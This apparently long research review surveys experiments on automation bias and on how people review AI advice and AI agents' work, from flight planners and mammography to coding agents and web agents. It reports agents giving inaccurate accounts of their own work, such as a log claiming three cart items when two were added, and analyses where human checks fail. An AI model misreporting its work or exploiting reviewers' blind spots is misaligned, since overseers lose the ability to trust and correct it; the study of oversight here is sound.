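In the 2000 experiment, the researchers attributed omission errors to reduced vigilance, and commission errors to a combination of ignoring relevant information and believing that the computer's judgement was better. For a reviewer of AI agents, this suggests that monitoring less is the main danger when the agent leaves a problem out. When the agent makes a confident false report, there is also the danger that the reviewer will believe the agent's judgement is better.

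### Watching a machine instead of doing the work

People may also understand a situation less well when a machine has been handling it for them, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, says that flight management systems have greatly improved the accuracy of navigation but also make potentially catastrophic errors possible, including out-of-the-loop errors.

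In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's rules. Some participants made the decisions themselves, some shared them with the program, and some watched while it decided everything. Then the program failed and the participants had to continue alone. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide and had less situation awareness. The loss of awareness was smaller among those who had shared the decisions.

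Endsley and Kiris measured each level of situation awareness separately. Under full automation, people perceived the basic facts about as well as before but understood them less well. If they had stopped watching, their perception should have suffered too. The researchers concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively working with the information to passively receiving it.

The pilots in the flight-planning study had a recommendation that may have biased how they judged the alternatives, whereas Endsley and Kiris's participants had no advice to follow once the program failed. So automation can weaken a person's understanding even when she has no bad advice in front of her. For example, an engineer who has watched an agent run a database for six months may know that the backups happen each night but not be able to explain what would make one fail.

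In the storm case, the pilots had reason to doubt the forecast before they chose a route, but assumptions can also fail afterward. In a study published in 2003, Emilie Muthard and Christopher Wickens had pilots select a flight plan, with or without help from automation, and then monitor it while conditions changed. The pilots often failed to revise plans that the changes had made worse. Crews also carry on with outdated plans when they have no automated planner, as the crew of Flight 1420 did. The experiment therefore suggests that review should continue after approval, whether or not automation helped choose the plan.

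### Losing the skill needed to check

The experiments so far lasted a few hours at most. Over months, a reviewer may also lose the skill she needs to recognise a bad answer. *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* tests this, as does Volz's master's thesis on the same work, *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018).

The researchers first interviewed six pilots about how they plan flights. The pilots preferred to let a computer do exact calculations, but they also made a rough estimate to check whether the result was plausible. They thought people needed to learn the calculations by hand to be able to tell when a number looks wrong, and that inexperienced pilots might not question the computer.

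The researchers then taught students with no flight-planning experience to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule. Every student had to score 100% on a practice test before starting. They came back for five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 of the 59 completed them all. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, some continued by hand, some used an automated version of the tool, and some alternated between the two.

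| Method in the three middle sessions | Students | Correct in first session | Correct in last session | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 18 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | 36 points |
| Automated | 16 | 77% | 37% | 40 points |

The automated group lost twice as much as the group that worked by hand. This was the only statistically significant difference between groups, and it was barely significant. The automated group also found the work more demanding at the end than at the beginning, while the other two groups showed no significant change.

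The group that worked by hand got worse too, mostly between the first and second sessions. The researchers gave nobody feedback after a session, so students could repeat a mistake without knowing it, like a reviewer who never learns which of her approvals were wrong. Practice without feedback kept this group's skill roughly level after the first drop but did not restore it.

The experiment shows that using the tool didn't preserve the skill as well as working by hand did. It doesn't show that using automation damages a skill, because no group went the eight weeks without doing the task at all, and such a group might have lost just as much as the automated one. The students were also beginners who had learned the skill only days before the experiment started, so the results may exaggerate how much skill an experienced engineer would lose.

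A study of airline pilots suggests that experts keep some skills much better than others. The psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they were seven captains and nine first officers with an average of 17,844 flight hours. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

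The second group of skills is closer to what a reviewer needs. She has to know what state the system should be in and notice when a report doesn't match it, but she rarely has to type the migration commands. If pilots with nearly 18,000 flight hours can get worse at these skills, an engineer who has stopped doing the work probably can too, even after a long career.

### From flight planners to AI agents

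Like a present-day agent, the flight planner produced a complete and plausible plan and was right in most cases, but its plan left out the assumption that mattered. The pilots in the automatic group had also seen it do well, since all the pilots took the cases in the same order and the poor suggestion came after two reasonable ones.

The planner's specific weakness is now dated. Layton and colleagues wrote that no feasible method existed for a computer to reason about such complex and uncertain events, and they expected full automation of flight planning to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. A current AI model can discuss how a storm might depart from its forecast and propose a second route in case it does. But the old planner relied on the forecast every time, so a pilot who had been caught out once could learn to check for that. An AI agent may overlook a failed backup one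 day and misread a customer's request the next, so its reviewer has no single weakness to check for.

The pilots also had better access to evidence than many reviewers do. Their screens showed radar, winds and alternative routes, none of which came from the planner's own account of its work. They could draw a rival route and see almost immediately how much fuel it would use. A reviewer of 2,000 lines of code can't write a rival version to compare. If her approval screen shows only the agent's trace, she will probably do worse than the pilots, who were judging a simpler plan and had more evidence to check it against.

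However, she can question an agent, while the pilots could only change the planner's settings. If she asks what would have to be true for the migration to be safe, the agent may well mention the backup. The older experiments can't show how often a reviewer would ask this, or how often the answer would be right.

Airlines now use AI for the same task. Aerospace America describes Flyways, a program that proposes routes to dispatchers, often ones they would not otherwise have considered. When a dispatcher rejects a route, the program prompts for a reason, and it learns from both rejections and acceptances. The reason can supply information about weather or traffic that the program had left out. But if a dispatcher accepts a poor route by default, as four pilots did over Texas, the program could learn that the route was good.

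## Trials with doctors and legal reviewers using AI advice

The flight-planning experiment tested experienced pilots but no beginners. Medical researchers have compared doctors at different stages of their careers by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

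| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms. All three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would conclude that experience made no difference.

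All the radiologists could see the image, so they had the evidence to reject a wrong category. But nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how many they would have misjudged anyway. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares how nine readers assessed brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers against the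 AI's false alarms here, but nine readers are too few to show that it always does.

An AI's false alarm shows the reader where to look, but nothing on the screen points to a cancer the AI has missed. Adnan Taib and his colleagues at the University of Nottingham studied both kinds of error while tracking readers' eyes. Their test set had 60 mammograms, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for the missed cancers, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They also looked at these cases less. Most pilots in the storm experiment had examined the alternatives and judged them badly, whereas some of these readers probably never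 examined the cancer properly.

### Language-model advice with planted errors

A language model can explain its diagnosis, which gives a doctor more to check than a category alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether doctors catch errors in such advice. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unchanged. The other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

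Three doctors scored the answers for diagnosis, evidence and next steps without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. ChatGPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

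These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group's first-choice diagnoses were right about 62% of the time on the other three.

The doctors had some of what they needed to find the errors: a description of each patient, other resources and an average of 12.5 minutes per case. But the comparison group received correct advice, so its high scores don't prove that the doctors could have solved the cases alone. Everyone had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't remove the problem.

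The scores also don't give a detection rate. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may have reached the right diagnosis without seeing the wrong one.

A smaller experiment, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, comes closer to measuring detection. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with these errors adequately, which implies a detection rate of 25–35%. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

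The doctors sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Since 65–75% of doctors failed to correct the errors, roughly three in ten seem to have edited a flawed draft without correcting its error. An edit therefore does not show that the reviewer found the error. How much the misses reflect poor checking also depends on the error. A doctor may recognise a false medical statement from memory, but she may need the patient's history to notice a missing warning.

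*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that omissions are harder to find in general. It also cites evidence that human checking can work well, reducing clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Invented statements may be easier to catch. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI-drafted notes described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the claim, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This fits the idea that experience helps, but the evidence is a single error.

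### Separating influence from agreement

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and generated diagnoses. The doctors could see its suggestions in only some of the consultations.

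When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Much of the agreement therefore didn't come from seeing the advice, and the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant seemed to help, since the doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

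The assistant's only input was the conversation, so if the doctor never asked about an important symptom, neither of them had that information. The doctor could have obtained some of the missing evidence by asking another question, but laboratory tests and scans weren't available. Similarly, someone reviewing an agent's trace may lack the same fact the agent lacked.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. If researchers record a person's opinion before she sees the advice, they can tell whether the advice changed her mind.

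In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the doctor saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. None of the model's errors were planted. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

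The researchers then looked only at cases in which the doctor and the model disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | Doctor thought at least one citation supported the model | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

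The doctors usually resisted a wrong answer when its citations looked irrelevant. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up a right answer for it in 15 of 23 cases. As Chanda and colleagues point out, no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, so these doctors had probably mistaken a passage on the right topic for proof, as the engineer did with the dated backup file.

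The doctors could see the passages, but the researchers had told them not to consult anything else, so they couldn't look for a better source. Also, 23 cases is a small sample, and the citations may not have caused the doctors to switch. The doctors judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have judged its citations more generously.

### Checking debt cases against the file

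*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In debt cases, staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. With no defendant to object, the staff have to notice for themselves if the company that bought the debt hasn't met the legal requirements.

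The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements, including that the company sued within four years of the last payment and that a sworn statement backs up the date of that payment. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the case file. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the original documents, and the reviewer can open the page with the quoted words highlighted.

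The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26% less time. They also rejected more of the defective cases.

| Defect | Defective cases | Rejected without AI | Rejected with AI |
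|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Requires an amended complaint | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The first row shows a difference of only one case, so only the second row shows a large gain. Students rejected fewer sound requests, which accounts for much of the overall improvement.

Worledge and colleagues measured reliance by comparing two students who reviewed the same case, one with the assistant and one without it. They counted over-reliance when the assistant was wrong and the student with it followed its answer, but the student without it got the requirement right. They counted appropriate reliance when the assistant was right and the student with it agreed, but the student without it got the requirement wrong. These counts are less precise than comparing one person's answers before and after advice, because two students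 can disagree for reasons unrelated to AI.

Judging by the assistant's accuracy on each requirement, roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. The students caught most of these mistakes but over-relied on the assistant in a few cases across the requirements. The gains from appropriate reliance were larger. However, the wrong recommendations include false alarms as well as missed defects, so the students may not have caught most of the defects the assistant missed.

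The students could open the full case file, so they had the evidence they needed. This trial also comes closest to testing critical assumptions. If the company sued too late, a judgment in its favour is wrong, even if the rest of the file is in order. But lawyers had put the date on the list, so the students didn't have to discover that the judgment depended on it.

### When people see a model's answers

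Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and AI together outperform either one alone on a wider range of questions. This complementarity is possible if they make different mistakes. The researchers recruited more than 420 people online, without selecting for expertise in the subjects, and compared them with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority vote was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Using each side's confidence to decide whose answer to accept raised accuracy to just 69.3%.

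The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly but only 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

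Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if people couldn't answer these questions alone, since a right answer from the model would help them and a wrong one wouldn't. They had the evidence to correct the model on some questions, where they could search the web for facts or reread a long story, but others required graduate-level science.

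In another condition, the model split each question into subtasks, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. The combined answer was wrong on all 17 questions about whether an AI assistant had behaved suspiciously in a conversation. This was apparently because the subtasks were about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was being deceptive. People could have answered every subtask correctly without considering the assistant's behavior.

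### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because the researchers counted different things. Worledge and colleagues' main result averages over all the assistant's recommendations, about 93% of which were right, while Dratsch and colleagues reported results for wrong advice separately. Advice can raise average accuracy and still mislead people when it is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors became much more accurate overall, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted with a wrong one.

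The tasks also differed in how easily a person could check the advice. A law student can compare a quoted payment date with the document in seconds, but a radiologist has to interpret a shadow, and competent readers may disagree about it. Having the source is therefore not enough to make advice easy to check. The radiologists had the mammograms and the dermatology doctors had the cited passages, but neither group had a specific requirement they could check against the source. Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistance may work best where people can verify an answer faster than they can find one.

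Like any checklist, the seven requirements can leave out an assumption, such as that the person being sued is the real debtor. If a debt company sues someone else with the same name, the file could still meet all seven requirements, and a student who checked each one correctly would approve an unjust judgment.

The medical trials have a related limit, because they mostly tested whether doctors would reject a wrong answer. A radiologist can work out the right category from the image, and in a written case the facts about the patient are true by design. The engineer, however, has no evidence against the migration plan until she thinks of the backup and opens its log. She would probably catch the problem less often than in a trial that put the evidence on her screen, but none of these trials measured the difference.

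More time helps a reviewer notice a failed assumption only if she uses it to check that assumption. The doctors in Pakistan had more time per case than the law students, but flawed advice still lowered the doctors' scores.

Experience reduced the influence of wrong advice in both studies of medical images that compared levels of experience, but in the mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. There is much less evidence about the effect of experience outside radiology. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

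Court records suggest that experts can also do worse than novices under bad enough working conditions. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests that the Los Angeles court had already handled and found six with defects that should have blocked the judgment. The court had granted all six. In the experiment, students without AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects. The court's attorneys often have months of practice, but they spend an average of about four minutes on each case and don't have the students' checklist.

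The students also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases that had no blocking defect, and the court may have read the requirements more leniently, so the comparison isn't a fair test of expertise. Still, a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the court's misses. A checklist and six extra minutes per case would probably help the court catch more of these defects than hiring more experienced attorneys would.

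## Experiments on people reviewing the work of AI agents

The doctors and law students mostly judged one recommendation at a time. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work receives a finished product or a plan with many steps, and has to decide which parts to check. Dissanayake and colleagues give the most detailed record of how people do this. They followed what programmers did between receiving an agent's code and handing it over.

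### Where programmers missed silent defects

All 36 participants could program in Python. Each did six short tasks with the kind of data a gym might keep, such as class times and members' charges. In each task, an agent wrote one function. The participant could read and edit the code, run it on examples, ask the agent questions and reread the full list of requirements. The code had to pass automatic checks before the participant could submit it, but participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

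Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a visible failure, meaning that the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a silent defect that passed the checks. One participant left no data for the last task, which leaves 71 silent defects across all participants. Participants fixed 28 of them (39%).

The researchers traced how far each participant got through the five steps of a catch.

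| Step | Tasks that got this far | Share of the previous row | What happened in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a silent defect | 71 | | |
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 65 | 92% | 6 relied on those tests alone |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 62% | 23 made only general checks; 2 fixed the defect another way |
| Obtained evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% | 5 examined a plausible risk, but not the right one |
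| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 | 86% | 5 overlooked or misread it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 87% | 4 tried and failed |

The five percentages are the measured values of the five factors in the formula for a catch, and their product is 0.37. The second is by far the lowest. If everyone who made an extra check had checked a relevant risk, and the later steps had gone the same way, participants would have caught about 60% of the defects. Perfect recognition of the evidence would have raised the share caught only to 43%.

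Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check, often by rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant asked the agent to write tests and then ran them, but if an agent has misinterpreted a requirement, its tests may well contain the same error. A participant who found a defect had noticed that the supplied example never tested one of the requirements, and so tested that requirement separately.

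Some defects were much harder to find than others.

| What the code had to do | What the faulty code did | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report the current status of each machine | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
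| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the first request it came to for each member, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

The defect that only one person caught was a single-character error. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the error shows up only if someone tries a class that starts exactly when another ends. The researchers had not seen such large differences between defects in their pilot, so even they could not predict which ones people would miss. The overall rate of 39% therefore describes these six defects, and another six could easily have given 20% or 60%.

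### Skill, practice and confidence

Programmers who rated themselves more skilled caught more defects. The 6 beginners caught 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers caught 39.1%, and even the 7 advanced programmers caught only 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups are very small, but the trend fits the chess results, in which stronger players found more problems within the task they were working on.

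Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Kahneman and Klein's second condition may explain why. People may delegate a lot of work to agents but seldom learn which defects they let through.

Participants did learn during the experiment. They completed three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then completed three more. They caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round, but they made better use of what they found. Of those who obtained revealing evidence, 11 of 15 recognised what it meant in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The share who checked a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, though that increase could be due to chance.

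This is what one would expect if practice helps because of feedback. But the experiment had no group that practised without feedback, and some of the gain may have come from participants becoming suspicious. One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass all three, said the result "made me think there might be a trap". Engineers at work also seldom get feedback within an hour.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. After every task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement, and in 34 of the 43 misses (79%) they chose 4 or 5. In the first round, the average rating was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. The twelve people who faced the back-to-back classes averaged 4.08, and eleven of them were wrong. These ratings are more direct evidence than the chess studies provided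 that people can't tell when they have missed something.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. So asking a reviewer whether she checked this plan as carefully as usual may be more useful than asking whether she is sure. However, participants gave these ratings after the work, and finding a defect probably makes people feel thorough.

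The figures for time have the same problem. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes fixing the defect. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, and neither reliably showed who was about to miss something.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that discovering the AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, such alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

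If a single success makes people relax, reviewers of an agent that is usually right will rarely be alert. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Averaged over all the tasks, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before they saw a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

### The aquarium tickets

These programmers had every requirement in writing, but people who give an agent an everyday task usually leave some out, and the agent has to fill the gaps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of what reviewers notice when it does. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that works in a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots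 of the pages it visits.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and they planned to visit four times in a year. The calculation is simple:

savings = 4 × (the family's tickets for one day) − (the family's annual passes)

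The answer depends on several assumptions about the day tickets, and any mistake in them is multiplied by four. For example, if the assumed youth price is $5 too high, the calculated savings are $20 too high for each child who pays it.

In six of the twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants affected noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Three participants saw that the price also changed from day to day, and they wanted different solutions, such as using the average, highest or weekend price. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong.

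The agent's assumption about residence seems to have come from each website's design. The aquarium's visitors had to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently treated the user as a non-resident. The Seattle Children's Museum listed all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently treated the user as a resident. Each time, it apparently took the easier path. This kind of choice is hard to find in a trace, which lists what the agent did. Leaving a box unticked is an omission, and among tactical errors, omissions were also the ones airline pilots most often left unchallenged.

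Other participants had a clue that something was wrong but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this somewhat defeated the purpose, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

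### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries for the second study:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- The specification left the process aside. It listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions the agent had made.

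Participants judged finished answers with each design, and they could still open the full trace. The researchers published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

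Reviewers did best with the specification, and also took longest with it. However, each design had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The data/frame theory would predict this, since a coherent account gives the reviewer a frame and little reason to question it. But an agent can visit the right website, search for the right thing and still take the wrong number from the page, and a flowchart shows mainly the first two steps. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, and said the other two designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

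### Listing requirements and assumptions

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Below the agent's answer, the interface listed each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unclear and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. It then listed the agent's assumptions. In one task about a dog, the agent had chosen the most common breed although the page offered others. Clicking an item took the reviewer to the relevant part of the trace, with the important words highlighted.

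Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
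| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The detection rate did not change. The whole gain came from two fewer mistaken rejections. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they also became more confident whether or not they had found the error. Confidence rose most among those who had missed it.

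These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have lowered accuracy moderately or raised it a lot. The effect on the time to catch an error was −0.65, and its interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. The rise in confidence after a missed error was 0.85, and its interval (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero.

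The researchers annotated the lists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. This made a false report easier to read without making reviewers more likely to doubt it. Software that produced such lists automatically would probably add its own mistakes, unless it tested each requirement against the world, which would make it an external check.

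The study may also have underestimated how useful the list of assumptions is. The tasks came from a benchmark that accepts one answer to each question, so a participant gained nothing by noticing that an assumption would not suit her own family. Several participants said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday work, and three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce the difference between any two interfaces.

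If the engineer's approval screen had a list like this, the line "Assumes that last night's backup is complete" would direct her to the one thing she needs to check, while "Backup exists" with a green tick would direct her away from it. Either line could come from the same trace, depending on whether the author of the list noticed that the backup was in doubt. A list of assumptions is most useful for choices the agent has identified as choices, and of little use for beliefs it never examined.

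A better view of the agent's work also had limited effects in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026). Participants found an average of 2.12 problems per session with an interface designed for inspection and 1.75 without it, but their success rates were almost the same, at 53% and 50%.

### Plans that look sound

A reviewer can also see the plan before the agent acts, as the engineer did. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The assistant planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, using three sound plans and three flawed ones. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct the assistant at each step, do both or do neither.

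The clearest flaw was in a currency task. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then, in a separate transaction, sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, but the assistant could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The participants' tutorial had explained this limit. The plan failed for all 127 people who couldn't edit it, yet only 20 of them (16%) said they didn't trust it. Of the 121 who could edit it, about 12% got both transactions done.

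In another task, the user asked the assistant to pay off a credit card and gave only the card's last five digits. The plan had no step for looking up the full number. Here too, only 20 of the 127 people distrusted the plan, but they had less reason to distrust it, because the researchers scored the final result as correct in 78% of the fully automatic runs despite the missing step.

People who couldn't edit the plans expressed distrust about 13% of the time, both across the three flawed plans and across the three sound ones. The plans were for different tasks, so the match is partly luck, but the results provide no evidence that people could tell flawed plans from sound ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them convincing. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

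Letting people edit the plans could also make results worse. On a task that involved setting alarms, the original plan was correct, and editing it reduced the success rate from about 92% to 79%. Correcting the assistant as it worked was more useful. In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan was sound but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could step in got the right result 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for those who couldn't. Most of those who could step in still ended with a wrong result, even though the wrong choice was on their screen.

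A current agent would be unlikely to forget half of a currency order. The finding that participants were willing to trust a tidy plan is less likely to be out of date. A better agent's remaining errors are also probably harder to notice than this one.

### Checking a test instead of the code

If reviewing an agent's work is so hard, people could review something smaller. One proposal is to have AI write assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a result meets a condition and raise an error if it doesn't. For the engineer's migration, an assertion could check that the new table has as many rows as the old one. Once she approves the assertion, it runs without her attention, but she first has to judge whether it is right.

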